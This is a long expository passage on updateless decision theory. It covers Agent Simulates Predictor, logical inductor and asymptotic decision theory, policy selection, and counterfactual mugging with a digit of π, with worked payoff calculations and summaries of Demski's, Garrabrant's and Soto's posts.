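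His main argument against separating acts from policies rests on what an agent is, not on average scores. He says an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, much as a shark's skin and muscles both serve its swimming, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. Advising the agent to take the small box when the large one is empty creates that conflict, because it costs the same agent a million dollars. This account of agents is appealing, but it assumes that a decision made on seeing an empty box should serve the agent who sees a full one. Someone who cares only about the world they can see will deny that. Demski allows for this view in a picture he describes as unfinished, built on his work on "Geometric UDT", in which an agent may treat the question of which world is real as part of the question of what to care about.

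He also concedes that an updateless agent needs a prior in addition to the decision-point, and that the decision problem doesn't supply one. Act-based theories don't need a prior. Evidential theory can work from the decision-point alone, and causal theory can work from the decision-point plus causal information. Each observation-calibrated problem has an optimal updateless procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them.

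For example, suppose that in the mugging one agent faces Omega's fair coin and another faces a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. Both see tails. If their subjective states contain only what they now believe about the result, and not the odds before the toss, their decision-points are identical, since in both the coin certainly fell tails and Omega wants $100. On average, a policy of paying gains the first agent $4,950 and loses the second $49.50, so no function of the decision-point alone can give both agents the right answer.

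MacAskill worried that an agent relying on its prior would ignore what it learns. For example, if you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but found that you prefer hummus after tasting both, relying on your prior would seem to mean still ordering avocado. Demski replied that the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior is to order whichever you turn out to like. This resolves the sandwich example, but Demski still lists the choice of prior, including which mathematical truths it should already contain, among the main open questions for updateless theory.

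## Agent Simulates Predictor: knowing the prediction in advance

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see what is in the large box. In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the box is closed, but the agent can work out what is in it by running the predictor's calculation itself.

The amounts are the same as before. As in Newcomb's original problem, the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to take only that box (to *one-box*), and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both (to *two-box*). In most versions the predictor reasons much better than the agent. Here it has less computing time than the agent, so the agent can know the prediction before choosing. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists a 2011 post by the user cousin_it as the main statement of the problem.

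A predictor with little computing time can still be reliable. The early versions of the problem used programs that search for proofs and gave the predictor stronger axioms than the agent. The predictor could then prove what the agent would do, while the agent could simulate the predictor step by step. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski notes that logical inductors don't need stronger axioms, because an inductor with enough computing time learns to trust what stronger proof systems prove. In his version, the agent has time to compute P_n, but the predictor only has time to compute P_g(n), where g(n) is much smaller than n.

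Let q be the predictor's price for "the agent one-boxes". The predictor might fill the large box whenever q is at least 95%, or it might put in $1,000,000 × q. If the agent settles on one-boxing or two-boxing, the predictor eventually predicts that choice correctly every time. It has to learn the choice over many rounds, so its early predictions may be wrong.

In this problem, the agent observes the number q by finishing a computation, so choosing as if q were still unknown is a case of logical updatelessness.

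### Why LIDT learns to take both boxes

Suppose the predictor fills the box in proportion to q. By stage n the agent knows q, so LIDT compares

one-box: 1,000,000q
two-box: 1,000,000q + 1,000.

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every q.

Exploration makes this worse. Suppose the agent starts out one-boxing and takes both boxes on a random 1% of rounds. The predictor can't tell which rounds those will be, so q is about 0.99 on every round. The agent gets $990,000 when it one-boxes and $991,000 when it explores. It learns that two-boxing pays better and does it more often, so q falls. In the end it two-boxes on 99% of rounds, q is about 0.01, and it gets $11,000 on a typical round. As exploration becomes rarer, this payoff drops towards $1,000.

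The agent now earns $979,000 less per round, but this gives it no reason to return to one-boxing, because it knows q in every round and the fall in q accounts for the whole loss. Within any single round, two-boxing still appears to earn it an extra $1,000.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gets the same result with a predictor that has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. He argues that LIDT, for the same reason, defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it. The opponent can't anticipate a random defection, so the agent does better when it defects at random, and it learns to defect all the time.

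*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives an argument that two-boxing may be right here for the proof-searching agent, which can't prove that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent and so has no guarantee that the predictions are sound. The argument is much weaker for a logical inductor, which can learn from experience how accurate the predictor is.

### Substituting agents into a model of the problem

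*Asymptotic decision theory* (ADT) dates from late 2016. It compares strategies by substituting them into a model of the environment and needs no exploration. The fullest account is *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, which the LessWrong user Diffractor posted in September 2018.

An *embedder* is a model of the environment with a gap where the agent goes. If F is an embedder and s is a strategy, F(s) is the utility the environment would deliver this round with s in the gap. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the true embedder uses s twice, once to choose the boxes and once when the predictor estimates what s will choose.

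ADT starts with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies, such as "always one-box" and "always two-box". In round n it does the following.

1. It substitutes itself into each embedder and estimates the result, E_n[F(ADT)]. It keeps F only if this is close to E_n[U], the utility the market expects the agent to get in reality. The permitted gap, δ_n, shrinks towards zero over time. This test is the *reality filter*.
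2. For each embedder still on the list, it finds the strategy with the highest estimate E_n[F(s)].
3. It picks the embedder that offers the highest utility in step 2, and does what that embedder's best strategy would do.

Step 3 is deliberately optimistic. If an embedder's payoff estimate is too high, the agent acts on it and gets less than it expected. If the embedder also overestimated what ADT itself would get, it is then more likely to fail the filter.

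This works only if the market receives information about the agent's actual payoffs. ADT therefore needs *fast feedback*, meaning that the deductive process must report the utility from round n by round n + 1. It reports an interval containing the utility, because the exact value could have infinitely many digits, which would make it hard for traders to settle their bets. ADT's deductive state thus accumulates observations of its past payoffs. With this record, the write-up proves that if the true embedder generates the payoffs, using fresh random bits each round, then E_n[F(ADT)] for that embedder converges to E_n[U]. Otherwise traders could profit from the gap by buying whichever quantity was priced lower and selling the other, in small amounts over many rounds so that luck evens out.

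In Agent Simulates Predictor, the true embedder assigns $1,000,000 to "always one-box", since even a weak predictor can learn what a constant strategy does. It assigns $1,000 to "always two-box". An agent using this embedder therefore one-boxes, even if it already knows the prediction q. ADT doesn't have to keep the prediction out of its deductive state, because the embedder recomputes the prediction for each strategy.

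The write-up's author is about 90% confident that ADT also does well in Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail, for the same reason. But ADT does not pay in counterfactual mugging. Substituting "always pay" for the agent's strategy changes Omega's prediction but not the coin's result. Because "tails" is already in D_n, ADT refuses for the same reason LIDT does.

### When several models fit the facts

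According to the write-up, ADT one-boxes *if* it learns to use the true embedder. The definitions also allow a rival embedder that could prevent this, which treats q as a fixed number and substitutes the strategy only where the agent chooses the boxes. When the substituted strategy is ADT itself, both embedders return exactly what the agent gets, so the reality filter keeps both.

If the predictor pays in proportion to q, then under the rival embedder, two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. When q is above 0.999, this exceeds the true embedder's $1,000,000, so the optimistic agent two-boxes, which lowers q. As a result, q settles near 0.999, and the agent gets only about $1,000 a round less than it would by always one-boxing.

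With a 95% cutoff, the rival reduces the agent's winnings far more. When the agent has worked out that the large box is full, the rival offers $1,001,000 for two-boxing, and the agent takes both boxes. When the large box is empty, the true embedder's $1,000,000 is the better offer, so the agent takes only the empty box. The agent therefore always does the opposite of the prediction the predictor acted on. The price q stays near 95%, and the agent takes only an empty box on about 19 rounds in 20, averaging roughly $50,000 a round.

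Researchers first ran into trouble of this kind in the game of *chicken*. Two drivers head towards each other. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. *Where does ADT go wrong* considers three embedders that all seem to match reality when ADT is in the gap:

- *Copy* puts the candidate strategy in both cars.
- *Spoofer* has the other driver respond to the candidate strategy.
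- *Delusion* has the other driver respond to ADT, whatever the candidate is.

Spoofer offers the highest payoff, because a driver who always goes straight would make the other one swerve. The critique concludes that two ADT agents would both go straight and crash. The 2018 write-up replies that the critique mixed up two different opponents. If real games kept ending in crashes, Spoofer would still predict that the other driver swerves, so it would fail the filter. Copy and Delusion both recommend swerving in that situation, so the agents would not settle on crashing.

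The write-up reports a different fault, in the original paper's theorem about an agent that follows the best strategy for a single embedder. According to the theorem, this agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list. The counterexample is an "evil" version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent takes one of two boxes. One box is shiny and worth $10 to the agent as an ornament. Omega works out which box *this particular agent* will take and puts $1,000 in the other.

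If the agent takes the shiny box with frequency p, then "always take the plain box" would earn 1,000p on average, and "always take the shiny box" would earn 1,000(1 − p) + 10. The agent keeps moving towards whichever looks better until the two averages are equal, at p = 50.5%. (The write-up gives 50.25%, which doesn't quite balance them.) Each constant strategy then averages $505, but the agent never finds the $1,000 and averages $5.05.

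That problem met the original paper's definition of fairness, under which any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff, though one could still call it unfair because Omega singles out one agent. The write-up also gives a counterexample in which nobody targets the agent. The agent scores 1 if it makes the same move as an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Either constant strategy scores 1, but the original rule mixes equally good strategies half and half, so it scores only 0.5 on average. The proof relied on strategies with equal utility being interchangeable.

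The write-up replaced the theorem with a conjecture. It calls an embedder *regret-free* if an agent optimising for it would never expect to do better by optimising for a different one. It conjectures that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, ADT does at least as well as an agent that optimises for any embedder that keeps passing the filter. The author had tried and failed to prove or disprove this, and suspected it was false.

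A month later, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) reported that chicken is a counterexample to the conjecture as stated. It adds another filter, which requires any embedder that ADT has a real chance of using to give the same utility whether one plugs in an action directly or plugs in ADT and conditions on ADT taking that action. With this and a stricter reality filter, the post proves that ADT's average shortfall against an agent optimising for the true embedder goes to zero. The proof assumes that the true embedder passes both filters, which the post calls very hard to guarantee, and that the market learns certain payoffs accurately on average.

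It also covers only a finite list of embedders. With an infinite list, optimism can be disastrous. Suppose that for every number k there is an embedder in which pressing a button gives k electric shocks and then a reward forever. However many shocks the agent has had, there is an embedder in which the next press will bring the reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

The new filter may also remove the result that made ADT interesting. A commenter on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* pointed out that the market's expectations, conditional on each action, form an embedder that always passes the filter. A competing embedder can pass only if it agrees with those expectations about the action it recommends, so it can't assign that action a higher value. The agent therefore does what LIDT does. The commenter knew of no case where the repaired theory beats LIDT, and added that an agent optimising for the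 true environment in this sense will two-box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee exploration.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the market's conditional expectations are the rival embedder that holds q fixed. *Where does ADT go wrong* had already suggested that a better reality check might turn ADT into something like LIDT.

### Fixing the policy before the prediction

Policy selection gets the agent to one-box without a list of embedders. It only needs the stages to come in the right order:

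f(n) < g(n) < n.

The agent chooses its policy at stage f(n), the predictor sets q at stage g(n), and the agent acts at stage n. For example, if n = 1,000,000, the agent might choose its policy at stage 19 and the predictor might set q at stage 1,000.

At stage 19, the market hasn't learned q yet, but it can learn how q depends on the policy. The predictor has time to repeat the agent's policy choice, including any exploration, so it knows which policy the agent has. The large box is therefore full when the agent tries a one-boxing policy and empty when it tries a two-boxing policy. LIDT never gets this evidence, because the predictor can't predict its exploration. The early market learns to value the one-boxing policy at $1,000,000 and the two-boxing policy at $1,000. By stage n the agent knows q, but it still follows its policy and one-boxes.

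If the agent waited until stage 10,000 to choose a policy, it would already know q. Every two-boxing policy would then look $1,000 better than the corresponding one-boxing policy, and the agent would do no better than LIDT. The predictor also couldn't repeat the policy choice, because it stops at stage 1,000. So f(n) has to be small enough for the predictor to reach it well before it stops.

According to Demski, the early market serves as the embedder. Because its prices do not yet reflect the prediction, it can treat the prediction as varying with the policy.

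He also points out that if the predictor uses a 95% cutoff, the best policy is to one-box with a probability just above 95%. An agent that one-boxes 96% of the time always finds the large box full and averages $1,000,040. Its two-boxing has to look random at stage g(n), or the predictor would leave the box empty on exactly those rounds. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to q, each percentage point of two-boxing earns an extra $10 and costs $10,000, so the agent should always one-box.

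### Who gains

Policy selection would also pay in the mugging if it chose its policy before the coin's result was known, whereas ADT one-boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor but refuses to pay in the mugging. Demski explains the difference in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018). In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that makes the updateless choice gets the money itself, which he calls *all-upside* updatelessness. In the mugging, the agent that pays loses $100, and the gain goes to another possible self that it no longer believes in. He calls this *mixed-upside*, because whether the policy is worthwhile depends on the odds assigned to the outcomes. Those odds don't matter in Agent Simulates Predictor once the predictor has learned to predict the agent correctly, because one-boxing then pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000.

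A commenter objected that in both problems the gains go to a different possible self. Suppose the agent works out q and finds that the large box is empty. If it one-boxes, it gets nothing, and the million goes to a version of itself that found the box full. Demski agreed, but distinguished the two problems by what a commitment does in each. Committing to one-box rules out some possibilities in a way that is definitely an improvement, while committing to pay Omega is a gamble. If the predictor is right about a committed one-boxer, that agent never finds the large box empty and so never has to one-box for nothing, whereas an agent committed to paying Omega loses $100 half the time.

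Someone could therefore accept the first kind and reject the second by making only commitments that leave no version of them worse off. One attraction of this approach is that it needs no prior over things like No-mega. Demski says all-upside cases require no trade-offs, only recognising the better strategy. He suggests an agent might use one mechanism for these cases and another, with weaker guarantees, for the mixed cases. In a later comment he says he still thinks in these terms but hasn't got any significant results from them.

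Another commenter argued that the position can't last because an agent that foresees the mugging would modify itself to pay, which is Garrabrant's point about reflective stability. Demski replied that this kind of consistency might be impossible to combine with logical uncertainty. That reply doesn't apply to an ordinary coin toss that the agent can see coming.

The distinction also becomes less clear if the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose it is wrong 1% of the time, whatever the agent's policy. A one-boxer then averages $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000. But when the predictor is wrong, the one-boxer gets nothing and the two-boxer gets $1,001,000. Someone who refuses any commitment that might leave them worse off therefore can't commit to one-boxing either. One-boxing means accepting a small chance of a loss for a much larger expected gain, which is also the argument for paying Omega. They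 could still accept a 1% risk and reject a 50% one, but they would then be weighing odds in both problems.

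## Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent learned the prediction by finishing a calculation, and one-boxing was the better policy whatever the result. In counterfactual mugging, a calculation can decide whether the agent collects or pays. Instead of tossing a coin, Omega picks a distant digit of π, such as the trillionth, and sets the rules before calculating it. An odd digit counts as heads and an even digit as tails, and the stakes are still $10,000 and $100. Suppose the digit is even, and Omega asks for the $100.

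*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* calls this *counterlogical mugging* and says it is trickier than the version with a coin because a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, whereas a world in which this digit is odd contradicts arithmetic. The post's author still feels that the agent should pay and that the two cases are essentially alike. To someone who hasn't computed the digit, odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950.

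### Finding out by thinking

With an ordinary coin, the designer could get the agent to pay by keeping "tails" out of the deductive state until the agent had chosen its policy. Suppose the designer disconnects the camera and every other source of reports, so that the deductive process delivers only theorems. "The trillionth digit of π is even" is a theorem, because one can turn any correct computation of the digit into a proof. It therefore enters D_n at some stage and has the same effect as "tails" did. The price of "odd" falls towards 0, and once it is below 1/101, LIDT refuses to pay.

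Removing that one theorem from the list wouldn't help, because the earlier lines of its proof would still imply it, just as the camera reports implied that the flower-planter was running. To keep the agent from knowing the digit, the designer would have to withhold a lot of arithmetic that the agent needs for other purposes.

The market may also price the digit accurately before the proof arrives, since Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to assign probabilities to the outputs of long computations. How far out a digit must be to stay unpredictable depends on how much time the traders have. Computing the nth digit of π takes little more than n steps, so a trader with polynomial time can do it on day n. If Omega used the nth digit on day n, the market's prices would eventually be accurate in time for every result. If Omega used the 2^n-th digit instead, no known method would be fast enough,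 and the price of "odd" would stay near ½ until a proof or a report arrived.

A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out that fair coins and digits of π differ when Omega repeats its offer. An agent learns nothing relevant about a fair coin by waiting, but an agent that works out the Nth digit of π after 1,000 days might pay if Omega first made the offer before then and refuse if Omega first made it afterwards. Such an agent does worse in these games as it gets better at mathematics. *UDT1.01* treats this as a defect, because an agent should never have to wish it were less intelligent.

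### Garrabrant's hidden bit

The game with the hidden bit b, which came up in connection with the ordinary mugging, was meant to isolate this difficulty. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant writes P_n for the agent's prices and Q_n for the predictor's. The agent knows the bit b_n by stage n, while the much more powerful predictor learns it only long afterwards. The predictor also has perfectly accurate beliefs about what the agent would do if someone fed it false values of the bits. The agent's action A_n is either 5 or 10, and its utility is

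U_n = (A_n + 100 × b_n × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

Dividing by 1,000 keeps the utility between 0 and 1.

For the bits, Garrabrant uses sentences that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, and gives them random truth values, rather than using the results of computations. He could hardly have used digits of π, because such a powerful predictor would know every digit that the agent had worked out.

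The predictor's power removes the trouble that LIDT had with exploration in Newcomb-like problems, where nobody could foresee the agent's random choices. Here the predictor can foresee them. If the agent didn't know b_n when it acted, exploring the 5 would earn an average of (5 + 50)/1000 = 0.055, and exploring the 10 would earn 0.010. The agent would learn to take the 5. (Garrabrant writes that it would converge to taking the 10, apparently a slip, since the rewards he describes favour the 5.)

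But the agent does know b_n. Suppose it starts with the best policy, which is to take the 5 when b_n = 0 and the 10 when b_n = 1, and explores the other action 1% of the time. The predictor's probability for "takes the 5 when b_n = 0" then averages 0.99.

| What the agent knows | Average utility of taking the 5 | Average utility of taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| b_n = 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| b_n = 1 | 0.104 | 0.109 |

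In both rows, the agent gets 0.005 more by taking the 10. When it explores the 10 after b_n = 0, the predictor foresees this and lowers its probability for the 5, but that round has no bonus to lose. The agent therefore learns that it gets more by taking the 10 after either bit, and soon it almost always does. The predictor's probability for the 5 falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, and the agent's usual payoff when b_n = 1 falls from 0.109 to 0.011. The agent observes nothing in any single round that connects this loss with its own choices.

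Before the bit arrives, the agent would want to bind itself to take the 5 after b_n = 0, as it would before an ordinary mugging. Any fine over 0.005 for taking the 10 would be enough, and would raise its average from about 0.010 to 0.0575. Garrabrant considers this wish to self-modify an especially bad sign for our ability to understand what such a theory will end up doing, because the agent that later acts may not be the one we designed.

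### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

Garrabrant's remedy for a Bayesian agent, going back to the prior, works because all the agent's later beliefs come from that prior through the formula

P(x | o) = P(x and o) / P(o).

The prior already covers every combination of a claim x and an observation o. When the agent returns to the prior, it sets aside the value of b_n but keeps its understanding of the payoffs and the predictor.

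In a logical inductor, by contrast, P_n is not P_1 conditioned on D_n. Between day 1 and day n, new traders join the market, some traders win money from others, and all get more time to compute. Anyone can recalculate P_1, but it lacks information about the digit only because it lacks information about almost everything, including how Omega behaves. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very start and deciding at once what to do about them. Demski replied in the comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the inductor's initial beliefs aren't good enough to detect muggings sensibly.

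An ideal Bayesian has the opposite problem, because its prior must already assign probability 1 to every digit of π, just as it does to 1 + 1 = 2. Going back to the prior therefore helps with Garrabrant's random bit but not with the trillionth digit. The agent needs beliefs that describe Omega well but leave the digit uncertain.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* treats this problem as a case of a limited agent trying to direct a more powerful one. For an ordinary coin, the early agent can write out a policy with one entry for heads and one for tails. For a logical coin, it can't write an entry for every set of theorems that its later self might have proved, so it has to hand control to a program that will know more than it does. It may not understand what that program will do.

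### Asking an early market a late question

If a later agent relies on its early beliefs, those beliefs must also cover questions that the early agent never considered. An ordinary logical inductor does this badly. By day n, its traders have explicitly bet on only about polynomially many sentences, while there are exponentially many questions of the form "what would action a in situation h do to my expected utility?" Traders' bets can also depend on the price of any other sentence, so computing one early price requires computing all of them.

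*UDT1.01* proposes arranging sentences like the rooms of an infinite hotel, with every sentence of length k on floor k. Traders betting on floor k on day m may consult only the prices, up to and including day m, of sentences no longer than k. They may spend only money they brought up from the floor below or left on floor k the day before. Each price then depends on finitely many others, so one can calculate afterwards what the day-m price of a sentence would have been, even if nobody thought of the sentence until much later. The author could not get the rest of the construction to behave as intended and encourages others to try.

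The early market also needs a limit on how long it can run on each question. The post suggests a limit proportional to the question's length, since reading the question takes about that long. One trillion has about a dozen digits, so the market gets a few dozen steps, far too few to compute the trillionth digit of π. The probability therefore stays at ½, and the agent pays.

If Omega bets on the third digit of π instead, which is 4, the post's author would keep the money because they already know six digits. They would also keep it if the bet were on whether 206,892,346 is even, because the answer is obvious on reading the number. They imagine telling Omega, "I might be updateless, but I'm not that updateless." If Omega spends months naming the billionth digit as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, the market has time to compute the digit, so the agent doesn't pay in that case either.

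The author likes this last result, but it means that the agent's answer can depend on how Omega writes a number down, even though the gamble is the same in either notation. The examples still show why it is hard to give a general rule for which mathematical truths a prior should contain, a question *Coherent Care* leaves open. In *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024), Martín Soto doubts that relying on early beliefs is worth it at all, because an agent can get trapped in bad ones.

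### Universal inductors

Before the hidden-bit problem, Garrabrant tried to give logical inductors a prior that an agent could return to. A *universal inductor* is a logical inductor with an empty deductive process. It assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits, and its prices form a proper probability distribution on every day, not just in the limit. To make it reason about arithmetic, one lets each bit stand for a sentence and conditions on theorems as they arrive. The unconditioned prices seem to be the missing prior, since they represent beliefs from before any theorem arrived.

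The decision theory Garrabrant tried to build on this has two parts. The first produces theorems. The second chooses a policy, a function from the first part's possible outputs to actions, that maximises expected utility under the unconditioned distribution. The agent then applies the policy to the theorems it actually has. This is the updateless rule with theorems in place of observations.

It fails because the unconditioned distribution already contains the digits of π. In the limit, a universal inductor gives a positive probability to every infinite string that some program can print, and a short program prints the binary digits of π. Call the probability of that whole string w. Once the inductor has seen the first k digits, its probability that the string continues as π does forever is

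w / P(the first k digits).

As k grows, more of the strings that start like π differ from it within the first k digits, so the probability of the first k digits of π falls towards w and the fraction rises towards 1. For example, if w is one in a million and the first k digits have a probability of 1.001 in a million, the inductor gives a probability of 99.9% to all the later digits together. Suppose Omega asks for $100 when some distant binary digit is 0 and pays $10,000 when it is 1, and the digit is 0. A policy of paying is then worth at most 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100, or about −$90, so the agent refuses.

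The inductor did not need to be told that the string was π or given any axioms of arithmetic. Garrabrant concluded that he had mistaken uncertainty about which theory holds for uncertainty about what computations output. A reasoner can be unsure whether the axioms of arithmetic are true and still know what a program outputs. *Two Major Obstacles* mentions universal inductors only to say that they don't work for this purpose.

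### Does Omega have to imagine a false digit?

The failure looks less serious given what such an agent earns. If the distant digit is a 1, the agent is nearly certain of this, so a policy of paying after a 0 costs it almost nothing, and it adopts that policy and receives $10,000. If the digit is a 0, it adopts a policy of refusing and loses nothing. Over many digits, it averages about $5,000, $50 more than an agent that always pays.

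This assumes that Omega looks at the policy the agent adopted with the true digit in mind. Omega might instead imagine how the agent would have reasoned if the digit had been 0. The imagined agent would be nearly certain that the digit was 0 and would refuse, so the real agent would get nothing.

That imagined agent isn't clearly defined, though. Some traders compute π by a familiar formula, others by random sampling, others in encrypted form, and others with programs that return an error message if someone alters their results. Omega can falsify only the calculations it recognises, so two agents that would behave identically in every real situation could receive different payoffs because one agent's traders calculate π in a way that Omega overlooks. On this view, the problem is unfair and nobody should expect a decision theory to handle it, because an agent can't be responsible for what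 it would do after someone had tampered with its beliefs.

I don't think this resolves the problem of logical mugging. The result about distant digits holds for the limit of a universal inductor, which no program can compute. At any finite stage, the inductor can't yet predict some digits, and Omega can pick one of those.

Omega can also run the game without imagining a false digit, by using an ordinary conditional probability formed before anyone knows the digit. Suppose that nobody can compute a certain digit on Monday, but everybody can by Friday. On Monday, Omega, which may itself be a logical inductor, sets p to its probability that the agent will pay $1 on Friday, conditional on the digit being even. On Friday, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability p if the digit is odd, and asks for $1 if it is even. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50, and refusing is worth nothing.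 An agent that reasons only from what it knows on Friday still refuses to pay and forgoes that $4.50.

### Scoring strategies by their average

Demski tried a different substitute for logical updatelessness in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*. His *average decision theory* lets the agent know the digit but compares strategies by how well they do over a long sequence of similar problems, so knowing the result of one makes little difference.

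The theory assumes a method for calculating what the agent would have earned with another strategy. Garrabrant's post named two obstacles (beliefs about actions not taken and updatelessness about computations), and Demski asked whether solving one would also solve the other. Given a sequence of problems U_1, U_2, ..., a finite list of strategies and a small margin ε, the agent does the following in round n.

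1. It recalls which strategy it used in round n − 1.
2. For each strategy on the list, it works out the average utility it would have earned over rounds 1 to n − 1 by following that strategy throughout.
3. It switches only if some strategy's average beats the current one's by more than ε.

The margin stops the agent from going back and forth forever between strategies that are almost equally good. Demski proves that the agent's long-run average is at most ε below that of the best strategy on the list if the strategies' averages converge and no finite number of choices affects the long-run average. Under those conditions the agent switches only finitely many times, and its long-run average equals that of the strategy it keeps after the last switch. If the past problems are too hard to evaluate exactly, a logical inductor can estimate the averages and the guarantee still holds.

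Suppose Omega uses successive decimal digits of π. Of the first ten (1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5), seven are odd and three are even. Always paying collects $70,000 and hands over $300, an average gain of $6,970 a round. Always refusing averages $0. If half the digits are odd in the long run, as they appear to be, always paying averages $4,950 a round. An agent with this strategy pays on every even digit, even if it already knows these digits. It would pay on the 4 in 3.14, where *UDT1.01* favors keeping the money.

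Asymptotic decision theory, which considers only the present round, refuses to pay here, as it does with an ordinary coin. In the comments, another researcher described Demski's averaging as a way to introduce artificial logical uncertainty. Demski hadn't thought of it that way but could see the point. He distinguished it from "un-updating", which would return the inductor to its state before it learned a specific fact. Averaging is more like pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing.

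The answer therefore depends on the sequence. If the sequence includes only the rounds in which the digit is even, always paying averages −$100, so the agent refuses, even though each of those rounds is exactly the same situation as before. More generally, if a fraction r of the digits in the sequence are odd, always paying averages 10,000r − 100(1 − r) dollars per round, and the agent pays only if r is above 1/101. The fraction r plays the same role as the prior probability of heads. Demski compares the sequence to a prior for this reason and suggests choosing the broader sequence when there is no reason not to. He is not optimistic about finding a universal sequence.

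The sequence that contains only even digits has a realistic reading, in which Omega looked at each digit first and played only when it was even. Such an Omega would never pay anybody, and an agent that suspected this would be right to refuse. A commenter on *UDT1.01* argued that the difficulty of computing the digit doesn't matter, only whether you trust Omega not to have computed it before making the offer. This is a good reason to ask how Omega chose the digit, but it doesn't settle the original problem, in which Omega fixed the rules first and would have paid if the digit had been odd.

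Demski lists other weaknesses. He doubts that one can remove the margin ε or the restriction to a finite list of strategies. The agent also chooses badly when a single early choice affects every later problem, because it ignores that effect.

### Choosing a policy before the digit is computable

Policy selection uses the early market P_f(n), which has not yet computed the digit, so the agent needs no theory of what would have happened and doesn't have to pretend not to know the digit. According to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent converges to paying as long as the digit is too hard for the market to compute by stage f(n). The market may have computed that the digit is even by stage n, but the agent has already adopted the policy of paying by then.

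How distant the digit must be depends on f. With Demski's f(n) = log n and exponential-time traders, the early market has at least polynomial time in n, which is enough to compute the nth digit of π. If Omega uses that digit, the market may already have computed it when the agent chooses its policy. The market won't have computed digit number 2^n by then. The designer could also choose a slower f, such as the logarithm of the logarithm, which leaves the early market too little time to compute the nth digit. For problem 1,000,000, the agent would then choose its policy at about stage 4 instead of stage 19, and by stage 4 the market has worked out much less about everything else too. In the trade-off Demski accepts, an agent that pays over easier digits has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously and takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies.

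He also considers policy selection better than average decision theory because it doesn't require placing the problem in an arbitrary sequence. His own formula makes this contrast less sharp. As in XOR blackmail, the early market has no information about which problem the agent faces, so it ranks policies by how they do across a block of problems, 524,288 of them at stage 19. If each problem uses its own digit of π and the market treats the problems as about equally likely, roughly half the digits are odd, and the market ranks paying above refusing even if it has computed every digit. Computational difficulty is thus enough to make the agent pay, but it may not always be necessary. Conversely, if Omega has filled the sequence with even digits, the market can learn this from earlier rounds, and the agent will refuse to pay even over a digit that nobody can compute.

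## How much to know before choosing a policy

In the problems above, an agent does badly if it chooses its policy after learning how the coin fell or what the predictor expects. It also does badly if it chooses before it knows enough to judge the policies. An agent that has never heard of Omega has no reason to plan on paying, and a flower-planter that hasn't identified its creator may prepare for the wrong one. In policy selection, the function f determines the timing, since the agent ranks its policies with the early prices P_f(n).

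### Choosing f

A logical inductor's prices are erratic in its early stages, and how much this matters depends on the problem. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy whenever the price of heads is above 1/101, so a market that prices heads on a fair coin at 1/10 still leads to the right choice. But in XOR blackmail, a tiny error in the price of termites is enough to reverse the choice.

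The designer picks one f for a whole sequence of problems. Suppose that, for problems around n = 1,000,000, the market isn't accurate enough about termites until stage 50 but has computed Omega's digit by stage 30. An agent may pay the blackmailer if it chooses its policy before stage 50 and may refuse Omega if it chooses after stage 30, so no single stage is safe for both problems.

Demski has no rule for finding the best stage. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he writes that he would be surprised if there were a principled way to choose f, but also if there were nothing formal to say about the choice.

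Demski also describes a problem, *Troll Bridge*, that he is fairly sure no choice of f solves. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as part of its exploration. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this conditional can prove the claim itself, so the agent concludes that crossing is bad and stays away. A slower f only delays the stage at which the market finds the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and a commenter doubted that it works.

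One reader of the post asked why an earlier stage shouldn't decide how to use stage f(n). With n = 1,000,000 and the logarithm as f, the market at stage 4 would decide how stage 19 chooses the policy. This would help if stage 19 had already learned something harmful and stage 4 could make it choose as if it hadn't. Demski replied that he would prefer a method that matches people's sense of what an agent should ignore when it chooses its policy.

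Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, answered that they had tried adding such levels. Each level protects more against harmful knowledge but also gives more power to a stage that knows very little. Two more levels would put stage 1 in charge. Soto thinks the general problem is unsolvable, because an early market is chaotic from having updated on too little and a late one has already updated on too much. An agent can know in advance which information to use only if it has already thought everything through or was lucky with its prior. He would rather study human priors and the situations agents actually meet than look for a theorem covering every case.

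### Observations nobody planned for

The infinite hotel of sentences is part of the work on UDT1.01, a decision procedure that doesn't rely on one fixed stage. UDT1.01 involves two kinds of observation. An observation is *plannable* if the agent can write an entry for it in its policy ahead of time, as it can for a forecast of rain. An *unplanned* observation also affects what the agent does, but the policy has no entry for it.

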